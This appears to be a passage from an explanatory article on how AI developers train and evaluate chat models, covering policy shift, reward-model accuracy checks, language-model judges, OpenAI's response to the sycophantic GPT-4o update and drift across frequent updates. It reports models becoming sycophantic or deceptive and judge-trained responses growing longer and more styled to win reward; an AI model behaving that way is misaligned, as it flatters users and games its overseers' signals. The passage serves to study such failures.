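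The short cycle limits policy shift because the feedback is always on responses from the current model or one very close to it. Jackson and colleagues say that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. They report that the method reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.1% and increased the share of edits that stayed in users' code by 2.3%. But users' reactions can be a poor guide, as the heart experiment showed, and collecting them faster doesn't correct that.

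Microsoft AI tests its reward model on two sets of human ratings. One is held back from the reward model's training data, and the other covers responses that the policy generated during training. If accuracy stayed at 75% on the held-back ratings but fell to 65% on the policy's responses, policy shift would be a likely cause. The policy's responses may also have become more alike and harder for people to rank. Measuring how often labellers agree on the same responses would help distinguish between these explanations.

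Microsoft also uses language models as judges, partly because it can change their instructions without waiting to collect data and retrain a reward model. But this means someone can change the training objective in minutes, so edits to a judge's instructions need testing as much as new comparisons do. Microsoft found that training with judges that used written criteria tended to make responses longer and more heavily styled. To control length, it worked out an acceptable range for each kind of prompt and penalised responses outside it.

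After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try models before release. These changes address the mistaken decision of April 2025, but they would probably have done less about the goblins, because a single mention of a goblin wouldn't justify blocking a launch and the pattern is visible only across many responses. The later investigation produced new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and tracing it to a cause.

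Frequent updates also make the choice of baseline important. Suppose each new version of a model is 0.5% worse than the last in some respect, too small a drop for a routine test to detect. At four updates a day, the model would be about 13% worse after a week, even though every version had passed a comparison with its predecessor. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would reveal the decline, provided the older version did not already have the fault.
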